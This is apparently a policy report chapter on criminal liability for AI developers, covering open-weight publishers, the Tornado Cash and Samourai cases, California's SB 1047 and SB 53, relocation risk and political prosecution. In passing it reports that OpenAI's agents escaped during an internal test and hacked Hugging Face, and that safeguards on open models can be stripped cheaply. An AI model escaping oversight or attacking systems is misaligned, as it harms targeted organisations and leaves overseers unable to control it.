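Many people who publish software lack the salary, manager and legal department that an engineer at an AI company has. In their spare time, they write open-source code, which anyone may read, copy and change, and strangers use it for purposes the writers never hear about. Some companies and research groups also publish the weights of models they have trained. Critics of personal criminal liability worry most about these publishers, because even a slight threat of prosecution can stop an unpaid contributor from doing useful work.

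The executive in the early-launch example gains $10 million and would pay $200 million to avoid prison, so the threat of prison stops the launch only if the chance of conviction exceeds 5%. Suppose a volunteer gets satisfaction worth $2,000 from publishing a tool and would pay $2 million to avoid prison. A chance of conviction above 0.1% would stop the volunteer. If the tool would have saved its users $1 million, society loses nearly all of that. Having to pay $5,000 for a legal opinion would also stop the volunteer, even if the lawyer would have concluded that there was nothing to fear.

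People who publish weights also lose control of the model, and they cannot rely on its training to keep it refusing dangerous requests. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This makes it unfair to punish publishers for every later misuse, but also makes careless publication more dangerous.

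### Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet

The nearest precedents come from cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrency transactions are public, so anyone can follow money from one address to another. A mixer combines many people's transactions to hide whose money went where. Some people use mixers for privacy, and others to launder stolen money.

Roman Storm co-founded the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. Its core programs ran automatically on the Ethereum blockchain, and by 2020 the founders could no longer alter them or shut them down. Prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors could try him again on those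 two because a deadlocked jury is not an acquittal. The conviction carries up to five years in prison.

Part of the statute punishes people for lacking a licence or registration, but another part covers anyone who transmits money knowing that it comes from a crime. L33tz reports in *DOJ Says It Will No Longer Prosecute Developers For Writing Code* that the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to do that. Prosecutors described him as running a business, not just posting code. According to the Justice Department's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (2025), he knew that criminals had moved more than $1 billion through Tornado Cash, and he kept the service going even after the FBI publicly blamed North Korean hackers for one of the thefts. He and his co-founders also promoted the service, paid for critical infrastructure and took out more than $12 million in profits.

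Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill founded another mixer, Samourai Wallet. Prosecutors first charged them with money laundering and unlicensed money transmitting, according to the IRS's *Founders and CEO of cryptocurrency mixing service arrested and charged* (2024). They pleaded guilty in mid-2025 to conspiring to transmit criminal proceeds. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, and fined each $250,000.

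The evidence against Samourai's founders was strong. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) reports that Hill recommended Samourai on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to "clean dirty BTC", and that Rodriguez publicly urged the hackers of a social media platform to send their takings through it. More than $2 billion passed through the service, and the government traced about $238 million of that, or at most 12%, to crime. Much of the rest presumably came from people who only wanted privacy.

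Samourai resembles Backpage, the advertising site whose staff helped customers break the law. An AI developer who advertised a model to extortionists would face similar charges under existing law. Storm's case matters more to honest publishers, because the jury convicted him without agreeing that he had conspired to launder money. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights and later learns that a criminal gang is using them can't take back the gang's copy, but it can stop hosting the download and promoting the model. If it carries on, prosecutors cannot use the money transmitting statute, and to convict it of helping the gang they would generally have to prove that it intended to help. A new AI offence modelled on that statute would require only knowledge, and after a few news reports almost every publisher of a popular model would know that some criminals used it.

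### The Justice Department's assurances

Federal policy had begun to change before either case ended. On 7 April 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to stop bringing cases that in effect impose regulation on digital assets (Cohen, Wible and colleagues, *DOJ Announces Policy Ending "Regulation by Prosecution" of Digital Assets*, 2025). Steptoe's *Deputy Attorney General Memorandum Ending Regulation by Prosecution* describes a shift away from pursuing exchanges and mixers for "the acts of their end users". Prosecutors still took Storm to trial that summer.

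Fifteen days after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, went further in a speech to the industry. "[M]erely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime," he said (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*, 2025). He added that contributors to an open-source project are not criminally liable unless they specifically intend to assist a crime or join a conspiracy. The department would not approve new charges for transmitting criminal proceeds if the software was truly decentralised, only automated transactions between users, and gave no third party custody and control of their money. It would charge people with licensing violations involving digital assets only if they knew of the legal requirement and wilfully broke it.

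Under Galeotti's policy, prosecutors can still bring other charges if they find criminal intent, and they will consider everything a developer did, including any services built around the code. Whether the policy would have protected Storm depends on whether running Tornado Cash's infrastructure made it more than decentralised software. A judge still sentenced the founders of Samourai to prison about three months after Galeotti's speech.

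Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, objected that the policy is only prosecutors' discretion and does not bind anyone's interpretation of the law. L33tz also quotes his argument that the First Amendment protects people who publish code whatever their intent. The policy applies only to digital assets, and a new administration could drop it. Galeotti's account of aiding and abetting is more reassuring for AI publishers because it concerns general criminal law. In May 2025 Representatives Tom Emmer and Ritchie Torres proposed a more durable protection for cryptocurrency developers, a statute that would not count them as money transmitters if they never control users' money.

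The cryptocurrency industry thinks the prosecutions have already driven developers away. In August 2025 a coalition of cryptocurrency groups told the Senate that the American share of open-source blockchain developers had fallen from 25% in 2021 to 18% in 2025. That is consistent with a chilling effect but doesn't establish one. The police did not arrest Storm until August 2023, so part of the fall probably came earlier. The American share can also shrink because other countries gain developers, and during the same years American regulators were suing cryptocurrency companies for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare developers of privacy tools with developers of similar software before and after the arrests. It would also have to account for developers who responded by publishing under false names, since they would seem to have stopped.

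### California's perjury clause

A 2024 dispute over a California bill shows how AI developers react to the mention of jail. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing more than $500 million in damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. An earlier version required their developers to submit a safety certification under penalty of perjury.

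Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, quoted the clause in a letter to Wiener. The developer had to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that its safety measures would not be enough to prevent them.

Under California law, people commit perjury if they wilfully state as true something they know is false. A developer who tested a model properly and mistakenly certified that the risk was low would not have committed perjury, but one who watched the model give working instructions for a nerve agent and then certified that it could not would have. Wiener told his critics that "[h]arms that result from a model are not perjury".

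Many people in the industry had a different impression. According to Brookings, the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The AI researcher Andrew Ng was more careful but still alarmed. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he asked how a team of developers could declare under penalty of perjury what harms a model might enable, when even leading researchers don't know. He also feared that, years later, an aggressive prosecutor might persuade a jury that precautions taken in good faith had not been "reasonable". He expected some developers to hire expensive advisers and others not to release their best work. Open-source contributors with no revenue could not pay for lawyers and auditors.

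Ng conflated the risk of a civil penalty with the risk of perjury. A jury that judged a company's precautions with hindsight might have made the company pay a penalty, but an honest certification would not have become perjury just because a jury later disagreed with it. Developers who didn't know what harms to expect could have said so.

Andreessen Horowitz conceded that perjury requires wilfulness but argued that the clause would still frighten executives, who would have to decide which risks to mention and might face charges for leaving out a disaster, however unlikely. That exaggerates the danger, since an executive who omits a remote risk in good faith has not knowingly lied. More convincingly, the firm predicted that lawyers would tell their clients to list every conceivable danger. That would make the certifications less informative, and it could happen even if no one were prosecuted.

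In his personal submission on the bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Jeremy Howard, head of the research laboratory Answer.AI, worried that its broad definitions "could inadvertently criminalize" well-intentioned work and that researchers would censor themselves. He did not mention perjury. He compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. The comparison works for most models, but the bill was aimed at models that might give a would-be poisoner a great deal of help, and a word processor gives very little.

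Most of the people these critics wanted to protect were outside the bill's scope. Brookings explains that the bill placed no duties on academics, small businesses or start-ups unless they spent enormous sums on computing. Andreessen Horowitz had claimed in a letter that the bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned a model (trained it further for a particular purpose), whatever the cost. But the same letter quotes a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 computing operations, which is more than any hobbyist could afford and three times the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would begin. The final version of the bill set a separate threshold of $10 million for fine-tuning.

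Some of the criticism of SB 1047 was justified. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that this would destroy open-source AI, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Brookings accepts that the wording was confusing. Legislators eventually made clear that the duty applied only to models the developer still controlled.

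They also replaced the perjury clause with civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024. Brookings thought removing the clause might make little practical difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win. If so, the clause had provided very little deterrence while giving the bill's opponents an effective talking point.

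A threat of prison can therefore deter people it does not cover. The volunteer in the example gives up if the chance of conviction seems to be more than 0.1%, and someone who has read that developers can go to jail for failing to foresee misuse may well think the chance is higher. The dispute doesn't show how many people would have stopped publishing, because the bill never took effect and those who described the fear most vividly were trying to defeat it. But developers who believed them would have been as frightened as if the claims were true. Legislators cannot prevent exaggeration, but they can make it harder by stating in the definition of the offence that honest mistakes are not crimes and that small projects are exempt.

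### Senator Hawley's bill

A federal bill caused similar alarm in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a powerful model. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed to ban Americans from importing AI technology developed in China, exporting AI technology to China, or doing AI research with Chinese institutions. The news site 404 Media reported that people who downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison.

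This reading is plausible. It treats a download as an import and applies the maximum penalty in American export control law, but that law reserves prison for people who violate it wilfully. Someone who tried a Chinese model without knowing about the ban would probably not have been guilty. A researcher who knew about the ban would have been in more danger, even if she had downloaded the model to look for hidden flaws. Hawley's supporters could reply that the ban was meant to stop Americans from strengthening a rival's AI industry, but examining a model that is already public does little to strengthen that industry.

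The ban on exports could have been worse for American publishers. Anyone in China can download a file from a public website, so a prosecutor might have argued that publishing a model's weights meant exporting them. The American government once took this approach to encryption software, and in the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that restricted his publication of encryption code. The digital rights group EFF says the rules chilled the speech of people like him and held back American business. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and the government eventually made it easier to publish encryption software without its approval.

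It is less clear whether model weights are speech. A programmer can read Bernstein's code and learn how it works, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading its billions of numerical parameters. A judge might therefore see weights as closer to a machine than to a text. If courts treated them as speech, a law against publishing them would be much harder to defend than a law against skipping safety tests.

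### The case for deterring a dangerous release

Publication can't be undone, which is also the best argument for punishing it in extreme cases. In the earlier testing example, a flawed model created a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm. Suppose this risk is spread evenly over the years people use the model. A company that keeps the model on its own servers might notice the flaw and withdraw the model after a tenth of that time, reducing the expected harm to $100 million. A publisher of open weights can't withdraw them, so finding the flaw before release prevents ten times as much expected harm as it would for the company.

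Lawsuits also deter small publishers less than large ones, because a volunteer or a small laboratory could pay only a tiny part of the damage from a disaster. Economists recommend adding prison when offenders cannot pay a large enough fine. Small publishers may have no employer to discipline them and no insurer to ask about their precautions.

Howard argues that openness makes AI safer, because more experts can examine a published model and no single company becomes a point of failure. He is right about ordinary flaws, which outsiders can find and help repair. But if a model can help someone build a biological weapon, releasing a repaired version doesn't remove the copies that would-be attackers have kept. More seriously, deterring one publisher achieves little if an equally capable model is already available from another country. Prosecutors should therefore have to consider what a release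 adds to existing dangers.

A legislature could make it a crime to publish a model's weights knowing that required tests had found a specified catastrophic capability, or knowing that nobody had run the tests. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards first, because people who download the weights can do the same for a few dollars at most. The publisher's guilt would then depend on what the publisher knew at release, not on whether someone else later used the model to commit a crime.

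### Whom should an offence cover?

Lawmakers can protect ordinary contributors by limiting an offence in several ways, but every limit also lets some dangerous conduct through.

| Limit | Whom it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power or training cost | Hobbyists, most academics and small start-ups | Smaller models with specialised dangerous abilities |
| Revenue | Volunteers, non-profits and young companies | A well-funded laboratory that sells little |
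| Role | Contributors who do not decide on releases | Little in a large company, but it may not protect a lone maintainer, who makes every decision |
| Knowledge | People who did not know of the danger | People who avoided finding out |

A threshold based on computing power covers more developers as computers improve. Andreessen Horowitz counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations in mid-2024, compared with none 16 months earlier. It also noted that the 1990s export limits on "supercomputers" would cover today's smartphones. SB 1047 added the $100 million cost threshold partly so that small companies would not be covered merely because computing had become cheaper. But dangerous models also become cheaper to train, so a fixed cost threshold stops covering them sooner, even as it protects small developers for longer.

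A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its free products are. A laboratory with rich backers could publish a model capable of mass harm without selling anything. Revenue limits are more useful for identifying who can afford audits and paperwork than for deciding who should go to prison.

Requiring proof that the accused acted knowingly is the most important protection for volunteers, because they seldom know what strangers will do with their work. On its own, this requirement rewards publishers who avoid testing. The law could remove that advantage by requiring tests above a certain level of computing power and punishing people who knowingly skip them. It could also limit the offence to whoever authorised the release, so that someone who fixed a bug in the training code would not be liable even if the finished model turned out to be dangerous.

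This combination would not reach a person who spends $2.50 removing the safeguards from a published model and posts the result, because that person is far below any computing threshold and usually has no particular crime in mind. The law should not hold the original publisher liable for such changes, as an early version of SB 1047 did by leaving liability with the developer however much others altered the model. Punishing the person who removed the safeguards would be fairer, but it would also threaten hobbyists who did it to write violent fiction or to study the model. It would also achieve very little, because anyone else could repeat the work in an afternoon. A law aimed at catastrophic models has to work before the weights are public, when only a few people can still decide to keep them private.

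## Would AI development slow down or move abroad?

A volunteer who fears prosecution may stop publishing, but a company can also move the risky work abroad. In 2024 the technology industry lobby group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that threats of perjury charges were "a surefire way" to make developers flee California. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody could test the prediction. Experience in South Korea and with American accounting law suggests that large companies seldom leave over such threats, but it tells us much less about whether they would move a single dangerous project and keep everything else at home.

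### Four ways to respond

A company that fears the law could invest less, by cancelling a model or hiring fewer researchers. It could move its headquarters, which may involve little more than registering elsewhere and relocating some managers. It could move only the risky work, for example by having a foreign subsidiary test a hacking agent. Or it could continue as before but struggle to find people willing to take jobs that carry legal responsibility.

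Moving the risky work abroad is probably the cheapest of these options and the worst for safety. Engineers can run an experiment from San Francisco on computers in another country. The company's investment and payroll would look the same, but inspectors could no longer see the experiment. In the invented example of the early launch, the company expects to gain $1.5 billion by launching before it has finished its safety work, so it would pay up to that much to launch from a country that allows this.

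Companies can often overcome people's reluctance to take senior posts by paying them more. Suppose a careful executive faces a 0.1% chance each year of a mistaken conviction and would pay $200 million to avoid prison. An extra $200,000 a year, a trivial sum for a large AI company, would make up for the risk. If the chance were 2%, the executive would want $4 million a year. But someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would take the job without extra pay, so the company could end up with a less cautious chief executive than before.

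### What keeps developers where they are

Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that take years to build and use a great deal of electricity. The American government restricts exports of the most advanced chips, so a company cannot ship them anywhere it likes. Its researchers have families and mortgages, and many could join a nearby competitor instead of emigrating. Its investors may also prefer to keep their money under American law.

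These ties make it harder to move a whole company abroad than a single project. A developer can rent foreign data centres while its staff, shareholders and head office remain where they are. How much it gains by doing so depends on whom the law covers.

| Whom or what the law covers | How a developer could avoid it | Main cost of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Work done in the country | Run the risky tests or training abroad | Renting foreign computers |
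| Companies based in the country | Move the headquarters | Disruption, taxes and lost staff |
| Models offered to customers in the country | Stop serving those customers | The profit from that market |
| The country's citizens, wherever they work | Put foreigners in charge | A smaller choice of executives |

A law is hardest for a commercial developer to escape if it applies to every company that sells models in a market, wherever the company is based. The European Union's AI Act already works this way. If the company in the example earned $10 billion from American customers, it would not give them up to gain $1.5 billion. But a law about what companies sell does not cover models they only use internally, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. To cover those models too, a legislature would have to regulate the development work or the people in charge of it.

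Countries sometimes punish their citizens for what they do abroad. The United States, for example, makes it a crime for Americans to bribe foreign officials even if the bribery takes place entirely overseas. A similar AI offence would apply to an American executive working at a laboratory in Singapore. Arresting the executive there would be harder, because most extradition treaties apply only to conduct that both countries treat as a crime. Still, being unable to return home safely would be a strong reason not to launch early.

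### The head of GM Korea

South Korea prosecutes executives for many offences besides fatal accidents. In July 2020 prosecutors charged Kaher Kazem, the head of General Motors' Korean company, with illegally using 1,719 subcontracted workers. The law barred such workers from production lines. According to Sung's *Will Kaher Kazem's Term Be Extended*, the company replied that the labour ministry had confirmed in 2013 that it was following the law.

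The justice ministry barred Kazem from leaving Korea. His three-year term ended without a successor, and Kim and Lee reported concern about a "CEO risk" unique to Korea in *Korea GM President Under Travel Ban*. A court cancelled an extension of the ban in April 2021, but Asia Economy reported in *Prosecutors Ban Kaher Kazem President from Leaving the Country Again* that the authorities had imposed a new one. In 2022 GM appointed him to a senior post at its joint venture in China, and the ministry responded with a third ban. Kim reported in *Kazem, President of Korea GM, Files Lawsuit* that he sued again.

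In January 2023 a judge sentenced Kazem to eight months in prison, suspended for two years, and fined the company 30 million won (about $20,000). Choi reports in *Court Sentences Kazem, Former Korea GM President, to Probation* that the judge faulted Kazem and other executives for leaving the problem unresolved after the company lost civil cases over it, and held Kazem most responsible because he headed the company at the time.

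Foreign managers probably found the travel bans more alarming than the suspended sentence. An executive with a suspended sentence is free to work, but a travel ban can keep them from their family and their next job for months before a court decides whether they are guilty. But the government had a reason for the bans. Sung reports that the former head of Audi Volkswagen Korea, whom prosecutors had charged in the diesel emissions scandal, left for Germany before his trial and did not come back. The head of Mercedes-Benz Korea also went abroad on business and stayed away after the environment ministry reported him to prosecutors.

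In both German cases, the executive left but the carmaker went on selling cars in Korea. An AI law could have the same result if a foreigner ran the company. Most heads of American AI companies would be leaving home as well as a job, so they would lose more by fleeing. Travel bans would stop some executives from leaving, but would also give foreign candidates another reason to refuse the post.

### What American companies in Korea say

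For its *AMCHAM Business Survey 2026* (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea asked its members what made the country less attractive for regional headquarters. Legal risks for chief executives and managers came third, at 54%, behind labour policy (71%) and rules that are unique to Korea or out of line with other countries' (61%). Tax policy was far behind at 23%.

Korea also fell to third place among chamber members' preferred locations for regional headquarters, with 11.8% of the votes, behind Singapore with 58.8% and Hong Kong with 17.6%. In *Korea Slips to Third Place as Regional HQ Destination* (2026), the chamber blamed regulation and labour rules.

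The survey measured companies' preferences, and the chamber had an interest in the result because it lobbies for foreign companies and was about to publish its policy recommendations. The sample was also probably small. The published percentages fit 56 answers to the question about obstacles, which would make 54% about 30 companies. The percentages for preferred locations fit 51 answers, so Hong Kong may have taken second place from Korea with nine votes to Korea's six.

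The timing also makes the Serious Accidents Punishment Act an unlikely cause of the drop. Korea ranked second from 2022, the year the Act took effect, until 2025. The Korea Times, in *US firms now favor Hong Kong over Korea for APAC headquarters*, notes that Korea held that position after strict pandemic lockdowns in Hong Kong and mainland China, so the drop may reflect Hong Kong's recovery. The newspaper reports that foreign executives do worry about the Act, but also about a new law that makes companies negotiate with subcontractors' workers.

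In the same survey, about 42% of companies planned to increase their investment in Korea in 2026, 47% planned to keep it steady and 11% planned to cut it. The survey measured plans rather than actual spending, and some companies might have planned to invest more under a gentler law. But companies that complain about legal risk are evidently not rushing to withdraw, perhaps because a factory or a customer base is harder to move than a regional headquarters.

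KED Global's *US Chamber of Commerce sees Korea's business penalties as trade barrier* (2025) describes a letter that the chamber, a separate and much larger lobby, sent to the American trade representative in March 2025. The chamber complained that Korea threatened foreign chief executives with prison or deportation over matters as minor as incorrect customs forms. It argued that other advanced economies would treat these as civil matters for the company, and that the prosecutions deterred investors and top recruits. The chamber was writing just before the United States set new tariffs, so it had a strong incentive to describe Korean rules as trade barriers. Its complaint about customs forms is still a fair warning against punishing minor paperwork errors with prison.

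### Investment after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts, and those who wilfully certify accounts they know break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. Section 404 also requires companies to test and document the internal checks meant to make their accounts reliable, and to have an outside auditor review management's assessment of those checks.

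In *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking*, Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones between 1994 and 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American companies cut their spending on research and capital projects relative to the others, held more cash and had steadier share prices. The changes were greater at large companies and at those that had spent heavily on research, which describes the leading AI developers well.

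Bargeron and colleagues could not rule out another cause that affected only American companies, though they knew of none. In *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, Albuquerque and Zhu (2018) re-examined the comparison and found that the decline had started in 1999, three years before the Act. The Act therefore cannot have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

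Albuquerque and Zhu then ran a narrower test. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth more than $75 million in 2002 had to comply with Section 404 in 2004, while smaller ones had until the end of 2007. The researchers compared companies just above and just below that threshold, 455 in all. Those that had to comply in 2004 increased their investment more than the others. They also got larger bank loans with less collateral, perhaps because lenders trusted their accounts more.

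Gao and Zhang (2019) used the same threshold but found that companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents, and that other inventors cited those patents less. The effect was greater at companies with a high risk of lawsuits. Both results could be correct, since a company can spend more money while choosing safer projects. If AI companies responded the same way, they would maintain their budgets but attempt fewer ambitious projects, which could be good or bad depending on which projects they avoided.

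### Where foreign companies sold their shares

Listing shares outside the United States is much easier for a foreign company than moving a laboratory. If the Act had frightened executives badly, foreign listings in the United States should have fallen first. In *Regulation and Bonding*, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) identified 1,503 foreign listings on American and British exchanges between 1995 and 2006 and examined how companies chose between the two.

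After the Act, large companies' listing preferences did not change, but small companies became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's Alternative Investment Market, which has lighter rules. The companies that seem to have switched to London, worth about $36.5 billion in total, were smaller and less profitable than those that listed in America, and more often used a lesser-known auditor. Piotroski and Srinivasan also found companies worth $24.6 billion, nearly all from emerging markets, that listed in America although their characteristics suggested they would choose London. Strict American rules may have attracted them, because a company from a country with weak investor protection can use such rules to show that it is trustworthy.

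Companies' own statements suggested a larger effect. Piotroski and Srinivasan cite a London Stock Exchange survey of 80 companies listed there, in which 90% of those that had considered an American listing said the Act made London more attractive. Yet large companies, as a group, chose where to list much as they had before. A law can make a country less attractive without changing many decisions, which is a good reason not to treat the Korean survey as a forecast of departures.

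Some companies avoided the Sarbanes-Oxley Act without going abroad. In *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley found evidence that the Act led small firms to leave the public stock market during the following year by selling themselves to private buyers. An AI developer could similarly keep its most dangerous models for internal use if a criminal liability law applied only to released models.

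### Separating prison from paperwork

None of these studies isolates the threat of prison. Bargeron and colleagues' comparison includes everything the Act changed, from the liability of directors and officers to the role of independent directors. They linked the larger declines at complex, research-heavy companies to the expected cost of Section 404, not to fear of conviction. Albuquerque and Zhu's comparison cannot show the effect of the threat of prison, because executives on both sides of the $75 million line faced the same criminal penalties for false certification. Their reassuring result, like Gao and Zhang's discouraging one, is therefore only about controls and paperwork.

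Research on executives' incentives is a little more relevant. The study *The Sarbanes Oxley Act of 2002* found that companies shifted chief executives' pay from stock options towards salaries and bonuses after the Act, and linked this shift to lower spending on research and equipment. Hillier and colleagues (2021), in *How did the Sarbanes–Oxley Act affect managerial incentives?*, argue that pay was only part of the explanation, because executives also began to respond differently to incentives to take risks. Fear of personal liability could explain that change, but so could closer supervision by independent directors.

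The Act's criminal provisions may also have changed less than executives thought. Piotroski and Srinivasan cite legal scholars who found that many of the provisions added little to existing law, and that prosecutors in the Enron, Tyco and WorldCom cases relied on older statutes. But executives may have expected the authorities to enforce the law more vigorously after the scandals.

AI offences could have stronger effects than Sarbanes-Oxley if they punish risky decisions as well as dishonesty. Under that Act, an executive who makes a bold investment and loses everything commits no offence if the accounts they sign are honest. An offence of lying to an AI regulator would also punish only dishonesty, and should do little to discourage research. An offence of negligently launching a dangerous model would punish the risky decision itself, so the American evidence gives less reason for confidence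 that useful investment would continue.

### California after SB 53

California eventually passed a narrower law, SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, writes that the law was weaker after the technology industry lobbied, and that legislators gave up liability provisions, among other things. The law's penalties are civil fines on companies.

OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. The request suggests that OpenAI was not preparing to leave. But it wanted a narrow definition of a serious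 incident, and the new duty would also bind its competitors.

SB 53 is a poor test of the prediction about perjury because violating it risks a fine for the company, whereas perjury could send an executive to a California prison for up to four years. The law has also required little of developers so far, which gave them little reason to move. State officials said that the July attack, the year's most notorious incident, did not meet its reporting threshold, as Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

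Moving to another state is also becoming less useful, because New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. California may soon require more. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, and kill switches. Companies' reactions to such rules would be better evidence of whether they leave to avoid costly regulation, but still wouldn't show whether they would leave to avoid the risk of prison.

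Congress could provide a more relevant test. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A developer could not escape such a federal law by moving from California to Texas.

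### When slower development is a benefit

Opponents of SB 1047 treated slower development as an obvious loss. Chamber of Progress quotes a letter from several policy groups warning that the bill could slow progress in science and medicine. If it did, some patients would die waiting for a treatment that a delayed model would have helped to find.

Supporters of stricter laws answer that the public also bears the risk of a hasty launch. In the example, waiting costs the company $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of expected harm. If getting the model later also costs customers $1 billion, society still gains $2 billion from the delay, but it would lose $1 billion if customers lost $4 billion. People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about these estimates, particularly the chance of disaster, rather than about whether executives should be careful.

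Delay can make a model safer only if the company spends the time on work such as testing and repairing it, rather than on having lawyers remove alarming words from emails. A vague offence is more likely to encourage the legal editing, while a clear list of tests at least directs the company towards testing. A law can also slow safety research more than it slows development. If it frightens a university group away from studying how models deceive their users, while a rich company hires more lawyers and continues as before, development becomes more dangerous without becoming much slower.

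### Rivals and treaties

The usual reply is that careful companies would lose ground to careless ones abroad. Whether this makes a delay harmful depends on whether the rival would have launched anyway. In the example, launching early carries a 0.2% chance of disaster, and waiting reduces it to 0.1%. Suppose a careless foreign rival's model would add another 0.3%. If the rival will launch anyway, waiting lowers the total risk from about 0.5% to 0.4%. But if the rival launches only because the delay lets it get ahead, waiting raises the total from 0.2% to 0.4%. With these figures, waiting lowers the total risk only if it has less than a one-in-three chance of provoking the rival's launch.

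A rival already working as fast as it can will not speed up just because an American company slows down. It may slow down too, if it depends on copying the leader's methods. Over several years, however, the rival could attract the customers and researchers that the American company loses, and then take the lead. A government might accept that risk for a delay of a few weeks but not for a long ban.

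Applying the law to every model sold in the country would reduce the problem, because a foreign rival that wanted American customers would have to run the same tests. The law would not affect foreign armies or rivals that were content to sell only in their home market.

An international agreement could do more. If the rival's government also required the tests, and the tests halved each model's risk, the total risk would be 0.25%, compared with 0.5% if both companies launched early. Executives would also have fewer places to move dangerous work, and extradition would be easier because both countries would treat the conduct as a crime.

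Bribery law developed in roughly this way. Congress banned bribes to foreign officials in 1977, and American companies complained that they lost contracts to competitors who could still pay them. Twenty years later, most other rich countries signed a treaty promising to make such bribery a crime. But China did not sign, and the countries that signed have enforced their laws very unevenly. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, since a government that wanted to attract developers could pass the required law without inspecting any data centres.

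## Could prosecutions be excessive or political?

Countries can enforce the same law very differently, and so can prosecutors in the same country. Because of this, critics of personal criminal liability worry about overcriminalisation, where crimes are so numerous or so vague that prosecutors rather than legislators decide who is guilty. They also worry about politicised prosecution, where officials target people for who they are rather than what they did.

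Under a vague law, even a fair-minded prosecutor can convict people who could not have known they were breaking it. Vague laws also make political prosecutions easier, although a vindictive prosecutor can use a precise law to charge an enemy while ignoring an ally who did the same thing. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the US Attorney General, warned federal prosecutors against "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to charge him with. Each additional vague offence makes that search more likely to succeed.

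### Why AI companies are exposed

Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a law about frontier developers would in practice apply to a few famous people. Charging one of them would bring a prosecutor far more attention than charging the owner of a roofing firm. The small number also makes bias hard to prove. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant claiming selective prosecution generally has to show that the authorities did not prosecute similar people, and the head of an AI company may have few close equivalents.

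Standards are also unsettled. According to Just Security, it is uncertain how prosecutors and courts will treat crimes involving generative AI. Every developer has probably omitted some test that an expert could later call essential. Under a broad negligence offence, a prosecutor might therefore find something to charge at any company, and could choose which one to charge for reasons unrelated to negligence.

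Governments also have other dealings with AI companies, and could use the threat of prosecution as leverage in them. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If a broad AI offence had existed, the administration could have added a criminal investigation to that pressure. States also have power over these companies. Delaware's Department of Justice approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring and, a year later, served the company with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack, as Karl Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Nothing suggests that Delaware acted improperly, but a company that needs an official's approval is in a weak position to resist that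 official on other matters.

### ChatGPT and the Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, faces two counts of first-degree murder and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. Ikner allegedly sent ChatGPT more than 200 messages before the attack. Lawyers for a victim's family say he asked how to prepare his shotgun for firing, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and when its student union was busiest.

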